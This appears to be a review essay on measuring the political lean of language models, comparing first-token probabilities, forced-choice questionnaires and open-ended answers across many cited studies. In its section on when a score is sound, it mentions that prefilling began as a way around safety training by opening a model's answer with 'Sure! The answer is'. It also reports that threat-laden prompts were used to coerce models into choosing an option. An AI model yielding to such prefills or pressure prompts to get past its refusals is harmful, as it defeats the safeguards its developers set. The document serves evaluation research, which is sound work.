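A model can favour the option labelled A or the option listed first, regardless of its content. If the original list has "A. Agree" above "B. Disagree", a researcher can separate these preferences by printing "B. Agree" above "A. Disagree". A model that prefers the letter A will move towards disagreement, while one that prefers the first position will stay with agreement.

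*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites evidence that an option's letter affects a model's choice more than the option's position does. In one study it cites, 43 models favoured "A" even when the researchers randomised the order of the options. In another, by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. Reversing a rating scale can also change the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this with survey questions given to a small model, Phi-3-mini, and its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

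Averaging over both answer orders removes most of the effect of a moderate bias toward one letter. Suppose a model without this bias would choose "agree" 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and a bias toward the letter A doubles the odds of whichever answer A stands for. When A means "agree", the odds of agreement rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. When A means "disagree", they fall to 0.75 to 1, or 43%. The average is 59%, close to the unbiased 60%, while a study using only one order would be wrong by at least 15 points.

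Written answers may be less sensitive to the order. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, gave four models MMLU questions with small changes, such as typing errors, swapped words and reordered options. They measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. H is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options. These are the results for reordered options:

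| Model | Mismatch between first token and text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers were more stable than the first-token answers for every model except Mistral 7B, for which the two methods usually agreed. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers were also less biased toward particular letters than first-token scores corrected with PriDe, which estimates the bias toward each letter and removes it. The first token was sometimes the wrong one to read, because Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

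Stability can be misleading on opinion questions because a model that refuses every time is perfectly stable. In *My Answer is C*, the smallest Llama 2 model's written answers had an entropy of 0.41 under the loosest instruction, compared with 1.19 for its first tokens. That model also had the highest refusal rate, and repeated refusals probably explain part of the difference.

### Newer models

Some models newer than Llama 2 have the same problem. Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often the most probable first token was a valid option on MMLU. The share was 85.9% for Qwen 2 7B, but 27.6% for Mistral Nemo, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. When the answer began with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the share rose to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 41.2%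 for Phi-4.

Even without the prefilled words, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% on these questions when the researchers compared only the letters' probabilities. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The probabilities can therefore carry information about the answer even when the model would almost never begin its response with one of those letters.

Whether the first token's probability matches the written answer depends on the task. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a match in one case but not in another. In the first, models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. On three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together held less than a ten-millionth of the first-token probability at the median. Yet when the two probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1, the resulting scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, averaging 0.86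 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the other case, the prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and listed five numbers to choose from. The models tended to start answering the quoted question instead. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave nearly all the probability to "A" and about five parts in a trillion to the five numbers. Renormalising over the five numbers still produced a forecast, but forecasts from three Qwen3 models were no better than chance (0.49). Prefilling the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the result to 0.62. A political study could make the same mistake if it quoted a survey question with its original instructions and then asked how a typical voter would reply.

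*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models. The models produced 32 million answers in the role of real respondents to four political surveys in the United States and Germany. First-token methods were generally among the worst at matching what those respondents had said.

The first-token answers were also inconsistent. The researchers reversed the order of the options and switched between lettered options and full text, then measured agreement between the resulting answers with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. For the largest models, kappa was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to output one of the options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own answer. Prefilling "My answer is" gave only 0.32, so prefilling, which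 worked well for Llama on MMLU, is not dependable on political surveys.

These figures measure how well models imitate voters. Debevc and colleagues' study of the Political Compass Test comes closer to measuring a model's own position. It compared reading the first token's probabilities with letting the model write an answer before it chose an option, using 12 matched English prompts per model. Writing an answer first moved the economic score 0.65 points to the left and the social score 0.72 points towards libertarian, but the confidence intervals for both shifts included zero. With the Qwen models' reasoning mode switched on, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Debevc and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic because so few prompts matched.

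None of these studies gives a current mismatch rate for political questions put to the leading commercial chatbots, but there is some reason to expect mismatches to persist. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the conversational version of Gemma 4 31B put 99.5% of the probability on a single opening token on maths questions, while the base version spread it more widely. If a model does the same on a political question and that token isn't one of the answer options, the score depends on the remaining 0.5%.

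### Questionnaire modelling

A prompt can also show the model which answers are expected. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains one person's yes or no answers to 60 policy questions, and the model predicts that person's answer to a further question. The answers come from 192 members of the Swiss parliament who filled in the Smartvote questionnaire.

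For each politician, the researchers renormalise the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They average the results and compare them with the real answers:

Bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who said yes

About 30% of the politicians agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 points, so its average prediction was about 51%. The version trained to follow instructions underestimated agreement by 26.5 points, which implies an average prediction of about 3%. It predicted the correct answer for 70.1% of the politicians, the same share it would have gotten right by answering "no" for all of them.

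This comparison is possible because the examples make "yes" and "no" likely next tokens. Without the examples, the base models usually had neither word among their ten most probable tokens. The examples also made the results less sensitive to wording. Across 50 paraphrases of each question, the standard deviation of the bias score fell from 30.1 points to 11.5 for the largest Llama model, but only from 25.2 to 21.7 for GPT-3.5.

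Much of the improvement comes from the format alone. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B was almost as stable (16.5 points) as with the real answers (16.2). The real answers helped the 405B version more (11.5 points, compared with 19.9 for random answers). The last example in the prompt also strongly influenced the prediction, so the order of the questions can affect the result.

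In questionnaire modelling, a low score means the model predicts the answers of a group of politicians without erring consistently towards yes or no. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still lean left when a user asks the same question with no examples. The method is useful for comparing a base model with its instruction-trained version, but it provides weak evidence about what a chatbot tells the public.

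### When the score is sound

The share of probability on the listed options, which Guo and colleagues call the option mass, limits how wrong a first-token score can be. Call it μ. If every answer that opens with a letter means that option, the true share of answers choosing option k lies between

μ × S(k) and μ × S(k) + (1 − μ)

The true share is at the lower limit if no other answer chooses option k, and at the upper limit if they all do. In the rent-control example, μ is 0.06 and the score for "agree" is 0.67, so the true share could be from 4% to 98%. If μ were 0.98, the same score would mean a true share between 65% and 67%.

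Guo and colleagues flag a test when the median option mass falls below 0.5. That threshold is lenient for measuring political stance, because at a mass of 0.5 the share could still lie anywhere in a 50-point range. Narrowing that range to five points requires an option mass of at least 0.95.

First-token probabilities can distinguish between options only if the options begin with different tokens, even when the option mass is high. Guo and colleagues tested a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and found that putting a space before each number raised the option mass on Qwen3 4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same token, the space, so its probability could not distinguish a 1 from a 5. Reading some of the full answers would reveal this problem and show whether the model's final answer matches the letter it starts with.

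For base models, the first token's probabilities may be the best evidence available, because these models often don't write a usable answer. But the prompt still has to make the answer options likely, usually by including examples, and those examples can bias the model towards the answers they contain.

Prefilling also raises the option mass, but it can hide refusals. It began as a way to get around a model's safety training by starting its answer with words such as "Sure! The answer is". If a model would normally decline to take a side on abortion, starting its answer with "My answer is" may produce a letter that no user would see.

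### Hidden probabilities and reasoning models

Researchers often cannot calculate the option mass for commercial models. According to Ahnert and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If "A" is in that list and "B" is not, the researcher knows only that "B" is less likely than the twentieth token. Another provider returned the probability of only the token the model had produced, so Haller and colleagues ran the same prompt several times and forced a different answer each time.

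When a provider returns only text, the researcher can sample many answers and count them. The counts include refusals and answers that open with other words, but the researcher cannot tell from them whether the model prefers an option or the letter that labels it. *GYROval* concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy in this case.

Models that reason before answering raise a different problem, because their first token begins the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning instead. But if r is one possible chain of reasoning, the overall probability of answering "A" is

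P(A | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(A | x, r)

and reading the letter after one chain gives only P(A | x, r) for that chain. Suppose 70% of a model's chains end up in favour of rent control and 30% against. Each reading might report almost 100% certainty for one side, and only repeated runs would reveal the split. By then the researcher has paid for the model to write out its reasoning each time, and first-token scoring has lost its main advantage, which is that it needs no writing at all.

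## Does a forced choice match what the model writes in its own words?

Even when a model's first token matches the option it goes on to choose, that option may not match what the model writes when it isn't given options. For example, a model might pick "agree" when it has to accept or reject the claim that cities should adopt rent control, which a questionnaire would record as a left-wing answer. The same model might then write three paragraphs of right-wing argument against rent control when a user asks for a blog post.

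### How the dispute began

The first studies of ChatGPT's politics gave it questionnaires designed for people. In January 2023 Jochen Hartmann and two coauthors reported that it had a left-libertarian orientation, and later that year Fabio Motoki and two coauthors concluded that it usually agreed with Democrats.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023) that people don't talk to chatbots this way. They asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the 62 propositions that Motoki's team had used. GPT-4 declined to give one on 52 of them and answered five directly. On the other five, it wrote that it had no personal opinions but then gave one. GPT-3.5 declined 33 times and answered 24 directly. When the models had to choose from a list of options, both gave direct answers about 80% of the time.

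Motoki's team recorded no refusals. Their prompt contained many propositions at once, ruled out explanation and required a fixed output format. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that OpenAI trained its models to obey such instructions closely because a request for a fixed format usually comes from another program, which would break if it received prose. They also point out that the team tested an older model than the one behind ChatGPT at the time. In the same prompt, the team also asked how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. According to Colin Fraser, a critic they cite, reversing the order of those two requests made the model agree with Republicans most of the time.

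### Taking the options away

Before IssueBench, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this objection experimentally in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 earlier papers that had given the PCT to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options, and only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

The researchers then relaxed the format in stages, first giving ten models the propositions and the four options without any instruction to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT model gave only one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. Of these, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, but only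 six were outright refusals. Sixty-three argued both sides and 22 argued one. Most of these answers therefore had political content that the PCT has no option to record.

More forceful prompts, such as one telling the model to pick an option "or I will lose my job", worked on some models but not on others. Both versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers, which left almost nothing to score on the PCT. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt added threats.

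In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote about each proposition in ten settings, such as a personal blog or a podcast. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on 199 of 200 texts. Röttger and colleagues compared the majority answer in these texts with that in the multiple-choice format. GPT-3.5 switched from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition.

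The researchers describe the open-ended answers as generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. Their percentages imply that, where GPT-3.5's answers changed, they moved right on four of six economic propositions and in a libertarian direction on 11 of 13 social ones. For Mistral, the figures were seven of ten and nine of 13. However, every change was towards disagreement, so the shifts could also come from a general habit of agreeing with statements in a multiple-choice test or disagreeing with them in blog posts. Such a habit would move a model's score in a direction that depends on how the affected propositions are worded.

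The open-ended prompts also pushed the models to take a side, with a request for a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The experiment shows that the side a model takes depends on the format, but it doesn't show what these models would have written if the prompt had let them stay neutral. Open-ended answers also varied with the setting. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 13 propositions, compared with 23 when the researchers reworded the multiple-choice prompt.

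Dustin Wright and colleagues, in *LLM Tropes* (2024), also found that a model's measured opinions vary with how researchers elicit them, according to *Framing the Narrative*. They studied recurring arguments as well as stances, and these arguments can carry information that is missing from a stance label. For example, a model might support rent control under one prompt and oppose it under another, yet warn about a housing shortage both times. Its argument would then be more stable than its stance. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their counts are weak evidence of how often current chatbots change sides.

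### Ten newer models in both formats

*Framing the Narrative* repeated the comparison in 2026 with ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. It covered ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics don't apply in all three countries, which leaves 23 combinations of topic and country. Gun control, for example, appears only for the United States.

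The researchers slanted the questions in two ways. They tested terminology with pairs of questions that differ only in loaded phrases. In one pair, about whether the UK should send military aid to Ukraine, "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion" in one version are replaced by "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" in the other. They tested premises with separate questions that have a built-in claim associated with one side, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits.

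Each question had a forced-choice version, in which the model rated its agreement from one to five, and an open-ended version, in which it wrote up to 50 words. Three LLM judges scored the written answers on the same scale. The models answered every prompt five times.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that slanted questions would affect open-ended answers more strongly. The table shows the gap between the average scores for the two opposing versions on the five-point scale.

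| Type of slant | Open-weight models, forced choice | Open-weight models, open-ended | Closed models, forced choice | Closed models, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Premises | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

The prediction held for premises in eight of the ten models, but for terms in only one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Loaded terms also made models switch sides more often in forced choice than in open-ended answers. Among the seven open-weight models, the rates were 24.0% and 9.8% of pairs, respectively, although the second figure depends heavily on the choice of judge.

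The premise result may reflect the wording of the questions more than the freedom to write. In forced choice, the model sees the statement "Immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers" and can reject it. The open-ended version asks how immigration does this, so a direct answer has to accept the claim. A model that explains the supposed mechanism will receive an anti-immigration score even if it would have disagreed with the statement. The two formats set different tasks, as the paper acknowledges, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Loaded terms may have had less effect in written answers because the model can replace or qualify them.

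The open-weight models' average ratings still showed agreement with both sides' statements in about a fifth of the topic-country combinations. For the closed models, the figure was 8.7%. The tendency to agree that could explain Röttger's one-way changes therefore remains, but it is no longer the usual pattern.

### How closely the two formats agree

For the seven open-weight models, scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. At that rate, about 18 answers on a 62-item questionnaire would fall on a different side when the model answered in its own words. This is close to the 19 and 23 changes Röttger and colleagues found, though the two studies counted changes differently.

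Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If 70% of the answers in each format favoured the same side, two unrelated sets of answers would match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa would then be (0.706 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.30, which is low for two measures of the same thing.

The comparison also contains only slanted questions, because the researchers asked their neutral survey questions only in forced-choice form. A slanted question tends to push the forced choice and the written answer in the same direction, which raises the correlation between them. The two formats might agree less on neutral questions.

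A correlation also doesn't show whether one format gives consistently higher scores. If every open-ended answer were one point further left than the forced choice, the correlation would be 1, but the two measures of the model's lean would differ by a point. Researchers who want to use one format in place of the other therefore also need to know the difference between the averages.

### How measurement error lowers a correlation

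Random error can make two formats look less alike than they are. A model's answers vary between runs, and a judge may misread some of them. Suppose X is the forced-choice score, Y is the open-ended score, and each is the sum of a true score T and a random error e:

X = T_X + e_X and Y = T_Y + e_Y

The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

R_X = Var(T_X) / Var(X)

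If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they don't change the covariance of X and Y. But they do increase the variance of both, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_X × R_Y)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for measurement error. If forced choice had a reliability of 0.8 and open-ended answers 0.7, the true correlation would be 0.58 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.78. The two formats would then share about 60% of the variance in their true scores.

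These reliabilities are assumptions, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on them. It would be 0.65 if the reliabilities were 0.95 and 0.85, but 0.97 if both were 0.6, in which case the two formats would rank answers almost identically.

The repeated runs in *Framing the Narrative* suggest that reliability differs greatly between models. Command A's highest and lowest forced-choice ratings for the same prompt differed by less than 0.02 points on average, so random variation in those ratings can explain almost none of the disagreement between formats. Its open-ended scores varied by about 0.3 points. For Qwen 3.6 27B, forced choice was noisier, with a range of about 1.5 points or more, compared with about one point for open-ended answers. A single correction for all seven models is therefore only a rough guide.

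The formula also corrects only for random error. A model that agrees with any statement it is shown will do so in every run, which makes its scores look reliable.

### Writing first and choosing afterwards

Debevc and colleagues combined both formats in one conversation as part of their 300-configuration study of the PCT. A model wrote an answer to each proposition and then saw a phrase such as "Final answer key:", at which point the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the four options. Some prompts asked for a short answer, some for a neutral one and some for explicit reasoning.

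The paper doesn't give separate shifts for the three styles. Overall, writing first moved the scores left and towards libertarian, by nearly two points on the economic axis in Qwen's thinking mode, but few prompts matched closely enough for this comparison. Many more prompts matched between Qwen's two chat modes. The economic score was 0.33 points further left in thinking mode than in standard chat. The social score was 0.20 points more libertarian, but the interval for that shift includes zero. The modes also used different temperatures and length limits. The small economic difference suggests that hidden reasoning adds little once the model is already writing an answer. If so, most of the larger shift in thinking mode would come from other differences between chatting and choosing immediately.

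Errors in matching the text to an option probably explain little of this for the larger models. Where the text ended with an explicit stance and the final choice was also clear, the two agreed in 95.0% of cases, but in only 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B. However, this check leaves out answers that never state a clear stance, which are the hardest to match to an option.

The two models Röttger tested gave more right-leaning answers to economic questions in open-ended writing than in forced choice, while these results point to a shift to the left. The models and tasks differ, but the conflict means researchers can't convert forced-choice scores into open-ended ones by adding a fixed amount.

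### Replies to politicians

Questionnaires use short, clear propositions, while real political messages are often vague or sarcastic. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) built the WorldPOLL benchmark from 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. They translated the posts into English where necessary and measured a model's stance on each one in three ways. The model answered five multiple-choice questions, such as whether it supported or agreed with the post. It also wrote a reply to the politician, and a comment to accompany the post when sharing it. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, labelled the reply and the comment as supporting, opposing, neutral or uncertain.

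The researchers compared the methods on 2,000 cases with one model, Gemma 3 12B. They first removed the 27% of cases in which fewer than four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. In the remaining 1,460 cases, the multiple-choice stance matched the reply 59.8% of the time and the comment 55.4% of the time. All three agreed 48.9% of the time. These figures probably overstate the model's consistency, since they leave out the posts on which its multiple-choice answers varied most.

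Mistakes by the judge account for some of the mismatch. Human reviewers accepted its label for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments, so even a model that never changed its stance would sometimes have appeared to. But an error rate of 11% for replies is too low to explain disagreement in 40% of cases.

Two annotators read 30 cases in which the three methods disagreed, with one response per method. They found that the judge had mislabeled three of the 90 responses and that 22 expressed only weak agreement or disagreement. Ten responses missed the post's main point, and nine cited a lack of information. In seven, the model reacted to a person, group or country instead of the proposed action. Similarly, a model given a politician's post about rent control could choose "support" because of the policy, then write a hostile reply because of the politician.

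All five refusals came from the multiple-choice questions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had found that offering options made ChatGPT refuse less. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that a forced choice always gets an answer when an open-ended prompt would not.

Osman and colleagues report that most models in their political results favour posts by American Democrats over posts by Republicans. They exclude cases where a model's stances contradicted each other, so the finding covers only posts on which its stance was consistent across methods. It doesn't describe everything the model would write in reply to a politician.

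### Four methods and the same direction

The formats can disagree about many questions and still show the same overall lean. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used four methods on 20 conversational models:

- He compared the models' wording with speeches in the US Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans.
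- GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- GPT-4o-mini also rated the sentiment of texts about 290 public figures.
- The models took three political tests, including the PCT, ten times each.

The conversational models were left of centre on average by every method. Six base models appeared centrist on the tests but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that base models often answer test questions incoherently, and that the resulting noise pulls their scores towards the centre.

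The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the report, which recommends that governments consider political neutrality when they buy AI systems. The publisher has a stake in the subject, but Rozado released the prompts, responses and labels, so critics can check them. A larger weakness is that the four methods are less independent than they seem. The comparison with Congress reused the policy recommendations and the texts about public figures, and the same model labelled both sets. If the writing prompts leaned left, three of the four measures would lean left too.

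Agreement on overall direction is also a weaker result than agreement on each question. Suppose a model gives 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing answers in a forced-choice test, and 30 of its answers change sides when it writes freely. If 21 left-wing answers become right-wing and nine go the other way, the left-wing majority shrinks to 58 to 42. But if all 30 changes go from left to right, the model has a right-wing majority of 60 to 40. The overall lean stays on the same side only if enough of the changes cancel out, and Röttger's one-way changes show that researchers can't assume they will.

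### When a forced choice is useful

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the PCT as a "consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison", but acknowledges that fixed options miss much of what a model might write. Researchers can score forced-choice answers without a judge and compare them directly with people's answers. Barmettler could compare models with Swiss politicians because the politicians had filled in the same questionnaire. Comparing longer responses in the same way would require matching essays by those politicians, which nobody has.

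Supporters also argue that forcing a choice reveals a preference the model would otherwise hedge. Some evidence from outside politics supports this. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single token. The models ranked the investments consistently and nearly always avoided an option with a lower return and a higher risk. But moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly inferior third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Political propositions don't come with a stated return and risk, so models may rank them less consistently.

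Röttger and colleagues reply that if a model takes a side only under pressure, the side it picks is poor evidence about the model. This objection is strong when we want to know what chatbot users read. If a chatbot normally explains both sides of rent control, few users will see the "agree" it gives when forced to choose. The objection is weaker when the model has to pick an option in ordinary use, for example when a program uses it to sort comments into permitted and prohibited ones. A forced-choice test that resembles that task is then more realistic than an open-ended one.

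Open-ended answers are better evidence of how a model behaves in conversation, because the model can stay neutral, qualify a claim or accept a slanted premise. However, a judge has to classify their stance, and prompts described as "open-ended" can still impose constraints that are absent when a user asks for a balanced explanation of rent control. Röttger's prompts demanded a clear stance, the models in *Framing the Narrative* were limited to 50 words, and those in WorldPOLL wrote as if posting on social media.

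The evidence supports using forced choice to compare models on the same test and to estimate roughly which way they lean on average. It doesn't support using a forced answer to predict what a model will write about a particular question, because the written answer may take a different side about three times in ten. Researchers who rely on a questionnaire can measure how often the two formats agree by asking a random sample of its questions both ways. With 100 questions, an agreement rate near 70% has a standard error of less than five percentage points.

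## Does a longer answer show a different lean from a shorter one?

Even when researchers let a model answer in its own words, they often limit the length of its answers. *Framing the Narrative* allowed 50 words and the Washington Post allowed 30, while a chatbot with no limit may write several hundred. If the lean changes with length, these tests measure the lean of answers that few users read.

There is little evidence on this. Nair and Wang found that the values a model appears to hold depend on how much it writes, but they studied small models and moral values, not political stances. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* examines responses on contested topics at six lengths and finds the same political direction in every model, but it doesn't report the lean at each length.

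### What extra room does to a score

Suppose a model writes about rent control twice, once in 50 words and once in 400.

| | 50 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing arguments | 2 | 6 |
| Right-wing arguments | 1 | 5 |
| Net count (left minus right) | 1 | 1 |
| Left share | 67% | 55% |

The two answers lean equally far to the left by net count, but the longer one is close to balanced by share, and a judge using the IssueBench labels might rate it "neutral/ambivalent" instead of "mostly pro". The share is the better guide to whether a reader gets both sides, because one extra argument matters less among 11 than among three. Neither measure accounts for the length of each argument. If the six left-wing arguments in the long answer were 25 words each and the five right-wing ones were 40, the answer would have 150 words of left-wing argument and 200 of right-wing argument.

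Short answers are also more likely to be one-sided by chance. Suppose a model picks each argument independently and picks a left-wing one 55% of the time. A three-argument answer will be entirely on one side about 26% of the time (0.55³ + 0.45³), but an 11-argument answer will be one-sided less than 0.2% of the time. The average left-wing share is 55% at both lengths, so a researcher who averages the shares will find no effect of length, even though counting one-sided answers would show a large one.

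This could explain much of the drop in the replication of the Post's test, where removing the 30-word instruction lowered the proportion of answers with only left-leaning arguments from about 80% to 62%. If the short answers had two arguments each and the longer ones had four, and the model chose each argument independently, the proportion would fall from 80% to 0.8² = 64% with no change in the model's lean. Real models don't choose independently, since arguing one side may make a model more likely to argue the other next. Still, a drop in one-sided answers doesn't by itself show that the lean has weakened.

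### Values in short decisions and long arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in one-line decisions with those they express in long lists of arguments. They tested five small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 7B and OLMo 7B) before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer.

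For the short answers, the models were given 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone called Emma should disclose her health status, and could reply only "Action 1" or "Action 2". The dataset lists the values behind each action, from a set of 301. In Emma's case, it lists honesty, courage and compassion among the values behind disclosure, and privacy and independence among those behind silence.

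Nair and Wang turned these choices into a score for each value with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. The values behind the chosen action are the winning team. Every value starts with a rating of 25, which rises when its side wins and falls when its side loses. The algorithm adds up the ratings on each side, so it initially predicts that the side with more values will win. In the paper's example, a model first chooses an action with five values over one with two, which raises each winner's rating by only 0.013 points. It then chooses an action with three values over one with four. This contradicts the algorithm's prediction, so the ratings move by about 4.5 points. A value's score therefore depends partly on how many other values the dataset lists beside it.

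For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma. The prompt told them to start with arguments for the action they agreed with and to order the arguments by their own value preferences. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and matched each one to values from the list. The score for a value v is

w(v) = −average of (position of the first argument that expresses v / number of arguments)

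If honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one answer and in the fourth of ten in another, its score is −(0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A score closer to zero means the value tends to come up earlier.

The paper's last step was to correlate the scores from the different formats. It describes the correlations as weak but shows them only as bars in charts, without the numbers. Short decisions agreed poorly with long answers whether the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Alignment training improved the agreement modestly, but it stayed low for Mistral and OLMo.

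The values inferred from long answers also varied with length. Values inferred from five arguments only weakly matched those from 10 or 20, while the 10- and 20-argument results were closer to each other. Nair and Wang repeated this comparison on 63 survey questions about public issues such as crime, health and automation, which are closer to politics than Emma's dilemma. Agreement was generally lower on these questions, and alignment training did not reliably improve it.

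Some of the disagreement between short and long answers is noise. When the researchers sampled ten long answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.9, the value rankings varied between samples, most of all for OLMo. This variation lowers the measured correlation between short and long answers, so OLMo's weak correlation may be poor evidence that length affects its rankings.

The scoring method is a bigger problem, because it changes with the length. The short format scores a value by wins and losses, and the long format scores it by position. Even among the long answers, the number of arguments affects the score. A minor value will often be missing from a list of five arguments, and the average leaves out answers that omit it. In a list of 20, the same value may appear near the end, which lowers its score even though the model's priorities could be identical in both cases.

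The instruction to rank arguments also makes the long answers unusual. People who ask a chatbot about rent control rarely tell it to put its own values first, and a small model may not follow such an instruction well. A model could also cite different values at different lengths and still take the same political side, since fairness can support either a tenant who faces a steep rent increase or a landlord whose costs have risen. The study is good evidence that a small model's one-line decisions do not predict how it will order its arguments, but it does not measure how far a current chatbot's political lean differs between 50-word and 500-word answers.

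Nair and Wang also found that models tended to give more specific arguments, as rated by GPT-4o, for the values they favoured less, so more detail need not mean more support. Some of these arguments were more detailed because the model added a rebuttal. For example, Qwen 2 rated respect and trust above avoiding conflict, and when it argued for avoiding conflict, it also explained why that approach could damage a friendship.

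### Eight models at six lengths

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* is closer to the political question. Salience means how an answer distributes its emphasis among arguments. The researchers asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Kimi K3, about 28 contested topics in neutral questions such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" The prompts set a limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or no limit. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gives 6,720 responses.

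Of these, 75 were missing because two models refused. Gemma 4 31B refused the question on legalising prostitution at all six lengths and the question on choosing a baby's sex at four. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the question on choosing a baby's sex at five of the six. Changing the length instruction could therefore turn a refusal into an answer.

The researchers compared the answers with a list of 243 key points, the main arguments for and against each proposal, which a professional debater had written for an earlier project. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked whether an answer asserted each key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Its kappa with two human annotators was 0.90 and 0.89, slightly above their kappa with each other (0.85). Three measures come from this and a further round of labelling:

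- Coverage is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts.
- Priority is how well a key point survives as the limit shrinks from 200 words to 50. A point gets 3 if the model asserts it in at least three of five runs at all four of these limits, 2 if it reaches that threshold at only some of them, 1 if it appears but never reaches it, and 0 if it never appears.
- Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that develop a key point.

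For elaboration, words that express two key points count half towards each. If a 50-word answer has eight words on one point alone and a four-word phrase that expresses both that point and another, the first point gets 8 + 4/2 = 10 words, or 20% of the answer.

To find the political direction, the researchers had two language models place the sides of each topic on a social axis, an economic axis, both or neither, and then checked the labels. Nineteen topics belong on the social axis and nine on the economic one. The social axis runs from individual freedom to authority, so an argument for abolishing the right to bear arms counts as authoritarian. A model has a positive tilt if it favours libertarian or left-wing key points. Because the list has slightly more of these key points, a model that treated every key point equally would still have a tilt of 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on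 the economic one.

| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.242 | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.362 | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.377 |
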